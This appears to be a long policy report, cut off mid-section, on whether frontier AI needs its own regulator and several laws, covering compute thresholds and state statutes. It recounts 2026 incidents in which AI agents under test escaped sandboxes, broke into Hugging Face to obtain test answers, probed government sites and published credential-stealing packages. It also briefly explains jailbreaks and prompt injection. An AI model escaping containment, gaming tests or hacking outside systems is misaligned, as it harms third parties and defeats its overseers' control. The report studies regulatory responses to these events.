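# Does frontier AI need its own regulator, and does regulating it take more than one law?

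## What is frontier AI, and what are the two questions about regulating it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies train these large models on vast amounts of data, and customers use them for thousands of different purposes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes them as advancing in scientific reasoning, autonomous decision-making and coding. Policymakers began to treat them as a separate subject of regulation in 2023. By then prominent researchers, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were warning that systems not much more capable than existing ones could help people mount cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or could copy themselves and cause harm without anyone directing them.

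There are two disputes about how to regulate frontier AI. The first is whether it needs its own oversight body or whether existing regulators and courts can manage. The second is whether one statute can contain the necessary rules or whether several are needed, covering different matters. People often argue about both at once, but answering one does not settle the other.

### What counts as frontier

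People use the word "frontier" in two ways, as Toner and Fist, researchers at two Washington think tanks, found when they ran workshops on the subject in 2023. Some mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, which moves as the field advances. Others mean any model above a certain level of danger, which still counts as frontier even after it has fallen far behind the state of the art. An influential 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by their danger. Toner and Fist thought the first definition was more workable because it directs regulators to the models they know least about.

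In that usage, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Legislators need a more exact definition, because a company has to be able to tell whether a law will apply to it, preferably before it starts training. American legislators have mostly settled on counting computation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is typical. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the act in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward).

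A legal line of this kind is a training-compute threshold. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A machine performing a billion operations every second would need more than three billion years to reach 10^26. Engineers estimate the total for a standard model by multiplying three numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

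Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, is almost exactly at the threshold. The figure is a total, not a speed, though *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mistakenly describes FLOPs as operations per second.

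Training on this scale is expensive, so few companies do it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, paired the same threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By mid-2026, the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test models before release. Those five are a reasonable but incomplete list of the American companies involved. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to "large" frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

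Toner and Fist give several reasons for counting training compute. For a given type of model, more compute goes with greater capability. Companies can measure it, and regulators can check the figure. A high threshold also spares small firms, since they can't afford to reach it.

But computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for danger. A new training method might produce the same abilities with far fewer operations. Developers could also avoid a fixed threshold by changing how they account for training runs. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. Workshop participants considered adding other criteria, such as scores on capability tests, the cost of development, or how widely people use a model. Toner and Fist found none of these perfect and suggested combining some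 of them with computation.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold of 10^26 operations will cover models well behind the leaders, and the legal definition will drift away from the ordinary meaning of "frontier." California's legislators anticipated this and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

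Rules for frontier models also leave out much of what worries people about AI. Algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, and a law with a very high compute threshold would not cover the simpler software that often causes them.

### The tools of regulation

Most of the argument is over a few legal instruments. An ex ante rule is a duty that applies before any harm has happened, such as a speed limit, which binds even drivers who have never hit anyone. Ex post liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm afterwards, such as when a crash victim sues the driver. SB 53 consists largely of ex ante rules. For example, it requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written account of how they test for and limit severe risks.

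Fines for breaking such a rule are separate from liability to people who are harmed. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish its framework, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and the money doesn't go to victims. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for certain harms, which was among its most disputed provisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that three successor bills, in California, New York and Michigan, left this provision out. People harmed by a frontier model can still bring whatever claims the general law already gave them.

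Licensing is the strictest kind of ex ante rule because nobody may begin the activity without a regulator's permission. Registration requires a company to identify itself, but the regulator doesn't judge whether its product is safe. The two can look similar on paper. Under the New York State Senate text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration requirement, since the text lists only names, addresses, major owners and contact people as the statement's contents, but a developer that ignores it breaks the law by operating at all.

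Legislators disagree about whether to require audits, which are examinations by someone outside the company. CSIS found that Illinois required outside evaluation of frontier developers, while California and New York each removed such a requirement before the final text and asked companies only to disclose how much they had used outside evaluators.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about specified failures or near misses within a set time. California allows 15 days from discovery and New York 72 hours, but both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most reportable events involve actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, which must be reported if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Without a report, a regulator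 could learn of such an event only through a leak or a whistleblower.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling prevents them from going further. Preemption can also be temporary, as in the bipartisan House proposal reported in June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). States can likewise override local law. SB 53 does this for local rules adopted in 2025 or later on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

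### Who oversees, and how many laws?

The institutional question is who should supervise frontier developers. One option is dedicated oversight, by a body created for the purpose with its own staff and legal powers. The other is the existing-regulator approach, which leaves AI to the agencies and laws that already govern particular sectors or harms. *Academics Call for Dedicated Agency for AI Regulation* (Eicher, 2023) describes a June 2023 event where both options had supporters. Participants accepted that a dedicated agency could check AI systems strictly before their release. They also thought that bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission were well placed to understand AI in their own fields. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University wanted the government to make better use of its current agencies before creating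 another.

The legislative question is how many laws it takes to regulate frontier AI and what each should cover. One statute might deal only with safety frameworks and incident reports, while a package might add laws on liability, chip exports or the data centres that supply computing power. The number of laws doesn't determine the number of agencies. The US Environmental Protection Agency administers the Clean Air Act, the Safe Drinking Water Act and many other laws, and several departments can share enforcement of a single statute.

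All four combinations of answers are therefore coherent, and each has a real law or proposal behind it.

| | A new body | Existing bodies |
|---|---|---|
| **One law** | New York's RAISE Act: one statute, which a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services administers | California's SB 53: one statute, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General suing for penalties |
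| **Several laws** | The scheme that Toner and Fist sketched: a new regulator with a registry of frontier models, plus separate rules for providers of computing power | The arrangement discussed in Eicher's account: aviation, consumer and securities regulators each handle AI under their own statutes |

Two of these examples need qualification. New York's new office sits inside an existing department and relies on the state's Attorney General to go to court. It is still more than a renamed part of that department, because it can make rules and a levy on large frontier developers pays for its work. Toner and Fist did not say how many statutes their scheme would need, but their rules for model developers and for computing providers would bind different companies, and a legislature could pass either set without the other. They also accepted that the registry could be run from an office within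 an existing department.

Keeping the two questions separate helps in reading current politics. In a November 2026 letter, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, called for action on outside evaluation of AI models, cyber and biological risk, accountability, and competition and open-source development. He also called for considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. That agenda could easily fill several statutes, but the letter proposes a Senate select committee on AI, not a regulator. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, a Maryland senator running for Senate majority leader, responded with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers. Such committees can hold hearings and prepare legislation, but they can't license a model or fine a company. A senator can therefore favour either committee without having a position on whether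 frontier AI needs its own agency.

### From the early proposals to December 2026

The idea of a dedicated body predates frontier AI models. In 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued for a federal robotics commission. Different agencies were dealing with drones, driverless cars and surgical robots separately, and Calo worried that none of them would develop a general understanding of the technology. The commission would mainly provide expertise to other parts of government and, at least at first, would not write its own rules.

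Andrew Tutt went further in "An FDA for Algorithms", a 2017 law review article. He proposed an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Tutt argued that learning algorithms resemble drugs in that even experts may be unable to predict what they will do from how they are made. The agency could set standards for most algorithms and require the most dangerous ones to be approved before release.

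The proposal reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He recommended safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. It was unusual for the head of a leading company to ask for its own products to be licensed, and some critics suspected him of trying to keep smaller rivals out. The political mood has changed considerably since then. CSIS observes that the heaviest state proposals have failed, while more modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law.

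*Options for an AI Governance Entity*, also from May 2023, is a draft memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It compares three places to put a new authority. A standalone agency would concentrate expertise and catch problems that fall between existing jurisdictions, but it would be slow and costly to set up and might struggle to recruit. An office inside an existing department would be cheaper and could use that department's powers, but it might also adopt the department's narrower outlook. A unit in the White House would be neutral among the agencies but could not regulate anyone directly. The memo also weighs ways of staffing the body. For example, rotating fellows from industry would bring current knowledge at lower cost, but they would raise conflicts of interest, and companies might hesitate to show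 them their products.

These four proposals are for different agencies, so an argument for one doesn't necessarily support another. Calo was concerned with robots and Tutt with algorithms in general. Altman's licences would have applied to models above a capability threshold, which is close to what legislators now mean by frontier AI. The SCSP memo starts from the opposite principle, that government should regulate AI by sector and by outcome, and the authority it proposes would identify high-consequence uses.

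As of December 2026, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union covers the most powerful models in its AI Act. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, although its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Senate Democrats are now debating how to set rules quickly once the new Congress sits, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

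## What sets frontier AI risk apart from other technology risk?

The argument for treating frontier AI separately comes largely from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which defined frontier models by their danger. The paper argues that three problems make these models fundamentally different from other software and from most other AI: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, released models are hard to keep safe, and capabilities spread quickly to people no regulator can reach. Its authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as from universities and think tanks.

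Events since then have added four premises. Harm can start inside a developer before it sells anything, and one model can affect every sector of the economy. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and some of what they learn from testing is too dangerous to publish.

Even if all seven premises are true, they don't by themselves justify a new regulator. A distinct risk may justify special rules, but showing that only a special body could apply those rules requires a further argument.

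### Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly

Engineers train a language model on a broad task, usually predicting the next token of a text, and find out afterwards which skills it has learned. Anderljung and colleagues write that a model's average error on this task falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but that particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, can improve suddenly. Other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. The jumps aren't the only reason a model's abilities are hard to predict, because models also gain abilities after release. Customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to tools such as a search engine. Users also discovered that models solved problems much better when asked to reason step by step.

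The best evidence from 2026 concerns hacking. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

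Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anyone following the trend would therefore have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview before long, and its early arrival was the main surprise. But a few months matter when progress is this fast. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a UK government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities now double every four months, compared with eight months in the previous estimate.

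Testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model's score depends partly on how many tokens the tester lets it use. Mythos Preview kept improving up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. An attacker who allows more tokens might therefore get a model to do more than its testers did. But AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the institute could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

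### Released models are hard to keep safe

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and run separate monitoring systems to catch what the training misses, but determined users get past both. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, an email might contain text that makes an AI assistant send its owner's private data to a stranger.

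AISI found several universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, against OpenAI's monitoring systems. It also sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities by changing its products and others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the software that detects misuse. So safeguards get better when skilled people attack them in advance, but nobody can tell how many weaknesses remain.

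A harmful request can look exactly like a useful one. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of persuasive writing, which a company might want for its staff newsletter and a propagandist for disinformation. Hacking skills also have both uses, because defenders have to find flaws in their software before they can repair them. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview became available. A safeguard that blocked every request to look for flaws would have blocked this work too.

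Developers restrict the release of some models because, when a request doesn't reveal whether it is harmful, they have to judge the person making it. By August both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two private companies were choosing which banks, software makers and governments would get the strongest defensive tools.

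### Capabilities spread quickly

In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but using a finished one was far cheaper. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one. They can get its capabilities in three ways: the developer may publish the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work), someone may steal the weights, or another company may train a model that is just as good.

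Anderljung and colleagues collected early examples of AI capabilities spreading quickly, though they warn that these aren't necessarily typical. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on public websites, against Meta's terms. The next month, a Stanford group used LLaMA and sample answers from an OpenAI model to make an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google DeepMind had a stronger model.

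More recent figures are similar. IAPS reports an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones in spring 2026. On that estimate, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of well under a year. The head start may have been even shorter for finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small models with public weights can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. However, recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

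The speed of this spread is a good reason to check a model before its weights become public, because the developer can't recall them afterwards. It is a weaker reason to create a national regulator, which would have no authority over a foreign lab that reaches the same capability a few months later.

### Harm can start inside the developer

In 2023 most people worried about what customers would do with a model. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and, on 18 August, announced tighter controls. On 20 September a model under test again reached the internet without permission. It was the first such case OpenAI had reported since tightening its controls, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn,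 2026). By then the company had also acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. It set its own condition for restarting, saying it would resume "only when we are confident" that further safeguards were in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It expected to have to pause again.

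Other companies have had similar trouble. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had also paused some of its training. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a case in which a model that Meta was still developing broke into another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test wrongly. The danger in this case came from independent testing, which is usually a safety measure.

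OpenAI's new rules illustrate what containment involves. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. A model must pass one review before staff may use it and another before its release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. The company admits that before the summer it did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools.

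A cost this large is an argument for a common rule, because a company that pays it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. OpenAI itself says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation to resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also warns that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

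Existing legal duties fit this problem poorly. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Its risk assessments cover released models, and unreleased ones only "in some cases", when a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's stricter promises are in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release it. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The company's leaders can overrule its safety advisers.

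OpenAI soon applied this commitment. In July outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have crossed its own red line. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical hacking abilities. It kept many Astra jobs paused but let others continue under stricter security, which it had itself judged good enough.

### One model can affect every sector

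The events of 2026 show that a frontier model's skills can threaten sectors that don't use the model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts how Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A bank that banned AI from its offices would still be exposed, because it runs on the same operating systems as everyone else. Companies in every industry also build products on the same few models, so a defect in one model could appear in hospitals and banks on the same day. This second risk is the one usually cited to set frontier AI apart, but the events of 2026 are better evidence for the first.

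Anderljung and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on sector rules alone. Such rules bind businesses that a regulator can easily identify, such as hospitals and airlines. They don't reach criminals and hostile governments, who don't apply for licences, so some of the most serious risks would remain. Anderljung and colleagues still think sector rules are valuable, and they exclude narrow systems from their proposal. They think a model built specifically to design toxic compounds, for instance, should come under laws aimed at that activity.

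### Developers know more than anyone outside

Much of what the public knows about the incidents at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. The company itself warned federal agencies that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on the agencies' websites over the summer. Outsiders sometimes find signs of incidents too. Transluce, a research firm that evaluates AI, saw signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, but OpenAI did not reply when Kahn asked about it.

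Outsiders had the same difficulty judging Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a 244-page technical document about the model. A hostile but specific blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, objects that the document's cybersecurity section gives no count of the new flaws the model found. The figure "thousands" appeared only in the launch announcements, without a list that others could check. Epoch AI found that some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

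Epoch AI could not work out how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The rise in recorded vulnerabilities came just as Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so heavier spending may explain much of it. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is heavily audited software, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had a false alarm rate of about 30% when it used Mythos Preview and two other models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell after the company adapted the models to its own systems.

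The gap in knowledge can be closed. AISI learned a lot about Mythos Preview quickly because it had access to the model and employed people who had been building such tests since 2023. Without both, an official reading a developer's safety report would be unlikely to notice what the report left out.

### Some test results are too dangerous to publish

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before the models did. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Both are hurrying to move their own systems by mid-2027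 to newer encryption standards that the flaws don't affect.

The companies had run these tests to learn what their models could do before releasing them, as most proposals for regulating frontier AI would require, but the results could help an attacker. A law that made developers publish all their test results would have made everyone less safe in this case, while secrecy leaves the public relying on brief official statements, which can conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. That same day, the NSA alone issued a separate notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports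 that the conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets.

In 2023, Toner and Fist suggested a compromise in which developers would report their results securely to a regulator, which would decide what to make public. This would keep the results from attackers only if the regulator could protect them as well as the developer does.

### From special rules to a special body

None of the seven premises is unique to frontier AI. For each premise, the table compares frontier AI with three familiar industries and shows which step of the argument the premise supports.

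| Premise | Chemicals | Ordinary software | Banking | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities appear unexpectedly | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Rules on testing, both before release and after major changes |
| Released models are hard to keep safe | Partly | Yes | Partly | Rules on monitoring and on testing the safeguards |
| Capabilities spread quickly | Partly | Yes | No | Rules on theft and on publishing weights |
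| Harm can start inside the developer | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Rules on containment and incident reporting |
| One model can affect every sector | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rules that apply across sectors, and an office to coordinate them |
| Developers know more than outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules on disclosure, and a body with expert staff |
| Some results are too dangerous to publish | Partly | Yes | Yes | A body that can keep secrets, whether new or existing |

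A new chemical can be toxic in ways its maker did not foresee, and a chemical plant can poison its neighbours before it sells anything. Unlike a stolen barrel of chemicals, however, a model's stolen weights can be copied without limit. Software can be copied this way too, and security researchers already keep newly discovered flaws secret until the maker has repaired them. But ordinary programs seldom attack anyone during testing. One bank's failure can damage the whole economy, and bank examiners keep much of what they learn confidential.

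This overlap doesn't defeat the case for special rules, because chemical plants and banks have them too. Frontier AI's resemblance to ordinary software, which people who see AI as a normal technology emphasise, is harder to reconcile with special rules, since most software reaches the market without anyone's permission. Supporters of special rules can reply that frontier AI combines the hazards of several industries, because it spreads like software and can also cause damage during development, as a chemical can. The incidents of 2026 make this reply much stronger than it was in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then in use did not yet appear dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely.

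The second step needs evidence about government as well as about AI. Most of the premises concern what a rule should require, and an existing agency could enforce many such rules if it had the staff and the legal power. Anderljung and colleagues mostly argue for the first step. They call for safety standards, ways to give regulators information about frontier development, and ways to make companies comply. The options they consider for compliance include a licensing system and a supervisory authority that could penalise companies. An existing agency could serve as that authority.

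The gap in knowledge is the best argument for a new body. Few people can judge whether a frontier model was tested well, and if a dozen agencies each hired two or three of them, none might have enough to examine a developer properly. Toner and Fist reported in 2023 that agencies lacked the capacity to regulate AI, especially frontier AI. They thought the office running their proposed registry could be a "seed crystal" for more expertise.

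But a government can gather experts in one place without giving them power over companies. AISI, a research body inside a British government department, has no such power but still carried out some of the most informative tests of Mythos Preview. Its weakness is that it depends on companies to grant it access, though Parliament could make that access a legal right.

The need for secrecy is an even weaker argument for a new regulator. When Anthropic and OpenAI found the flaws in cryptography, they reported them to the US government. The NSA already had the mathematicians and security clearances to deal with them, which a new regulator would have to acquire.

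## Can existing laws and regulators handle it?

The United States already has agencies that regulate cars, medicines, aircraft, banks and consumer fraud, and its courts hear claims about nearly everything else. Supporters of relying on existing regulators think these institutions can handle AI too, perhaps with more staff and a few amendments to the law. If they are right, frontier AI might still need some rules of its own, but it would not need a separate regulator to apply them.

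### The case for existing regulators

The argument for relying on existing regulators is that a model hurts people only when it is used, and different uses call for different precautions. A hospital relying on a model to read scans poses different risks from a swindler using it to write to pensioners. The Food and Drug Administration already knows how to run a trial of a diagnostic tool and how much harm a missed tumour can do. A new AI agency would have to learn this and its equivalent in aviation, lending and every other field, or else keep asking the agencies that already know.

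General laws cover much of what no single agency regulates. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a program writes the message. Negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care, product liability law makes manufacturers liable for defective goods, and computer-crime law forbids break-ins. None of these laws depends on how a model was trained, so they don't go out of date the way a compute threshold does. Judges also apply them to harms that have already happened, whereas a legislature writing rules for frontier models has to predict which harms will occur.

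Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years that people should be free to try new technologies by default, with regulators stepping in when real harm appears. He points out that many federal agencies already police AI in their own fields. He thinks a general licensing agency would slow down useful products and protect the companies that could afford its paperwork.

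Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, relied on existing law for the opposite reason, because she wanted more enforcement. In April 2023 she and officials from three other federal bodies announced that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Fortune (2023) reported that by July the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking about its data security and about false statements by ChatGPT. That December the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Khan's slogan is narrower than Thierer's position, though. It means that AI companies must obey existing laws, which leaves open whether those laws are enough.

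Britain adopted a policy of relying on existing regulators in March 2023, when a white paper set out five principles for AI, including safety and fairness, for them to apply without a new law. Labour was also content to leave most AI to existing regulators, but its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In June 2025 ministers put the promised bill off for at least another year.

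### AI as normal technology

The best-known theory behind this approach comes from "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. Models may improve in months, but their effects depend on companies building useful products and on people adopting them. Adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise, workers have to retrain, and hospitals and airlines have to make sure a tool is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions will have time to adapt.

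Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that many of the best defences lie outside the model. A model may not be able to tell a phishing email from a marketing one, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud when the message is sent. They therefore prioritise resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because these concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies' security. They look more favourably on measures that help governments learn about risks, such as transparency requirements and incident reporting.

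In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani, updated this position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They now describe AI as transformative, expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly and take seriously that it could automate AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. But they reject both the status quo and the expectation of superintelligence, and they call for institutional reform and much more work on resilience. Citing them in favour of leaving the agencies exactly as they are therefore misrepresents their view.

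The argument from slow adoption is strongest for job losses and other harms that require millions of people to change how they work. It is weaker for hacking, because a single attacker or badly contained test can do damage before anyone else has adopted the technology.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, made a more institutional objection in a 2023 piece for Brookings. He welcomed the work of Khan and other regulators, but argued that action sector by sector does not amount to a national policy. An agency can act only on matters that its statute assigns to it, so no agency can act on a problem that falls outside every statute. How much this matters depends on how big the gaps are, and the summer of 2026 was a good test of that.

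### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Without being told to, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source on 21 July. OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's announcement, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

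No hospital, airline or bank was using these models, and no customer had asked them to do anything. The incident therefore doesn't fit the usual case, in which harm occurs when someone uses a model, and only the general laws are left to apply to it.

### Computer-crime law

If an OpenAI employee had knowingly broken into Hugging Face, they would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Intent can be harder to prove when an AI agent does the hacking. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory by the law firm Alston & Bird, distinguishes three cases: a user orders a break-in, a user gives an agent vague instructions, and a company's agent does something nobody anticipated. The firm thinks prosecutors would struggle to prove a guilty state of mind in the last case.

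Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more optimistic about a prosecution. They cite a provision covering anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. Running a model built to exploit software flaws, with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world, could count as reckless. But recklessness in this provision applies to the damage. A prosecutor must still show that the access was intentional, and OpenAI had tried, though badly, to prevent access to anything outside the sandbox.

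Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 appeal over a program that copied itself across university and military computers. The court upheld Morris's conviction although he had not directed each step the program took. The comparison is imperfect, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines and misjudged how much damage it would do. So the case is more useful for proving recklessness about damage than for proving intentional access.

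Other facts could help a prosecutor. Alston & Bird note that the analysis would change if a company had disabled safety controls or ignored earlier warnings. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards for the test. It had also just described another case, in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In May, OpenAI agents had flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The date OpenAI learned of each event would matter a great deal in court.

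No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out a computer intrusion. LawAI considers it arguable that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies. It wants prosecutors to test that argument and Congress to amend the act to clearly cover developers who recklessly cause break-ins through AI agents. The amendment would not require a new agency, because the Justice Department already enforces the act.

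The threat of prosecution may also change behaviour before anyone wins a case. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and the containment the company relied on, because such a record can help defeat a charge of recklessness. Supporters of existing law expect it to work this way. However, the advice concerns what will look reasonable to a jury, and neither the statute nor the case law specifies how strong a sandbox must be.

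### Consumer protection and negligence

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The direct victim here was a company, Hugging Face. The FTC could argue that the intrusion endangered Hugging Face's users, or that OpenAI had promised better security than it delivered, but it would need evidence for either argument. Section 5 fits another incident much better, in which OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

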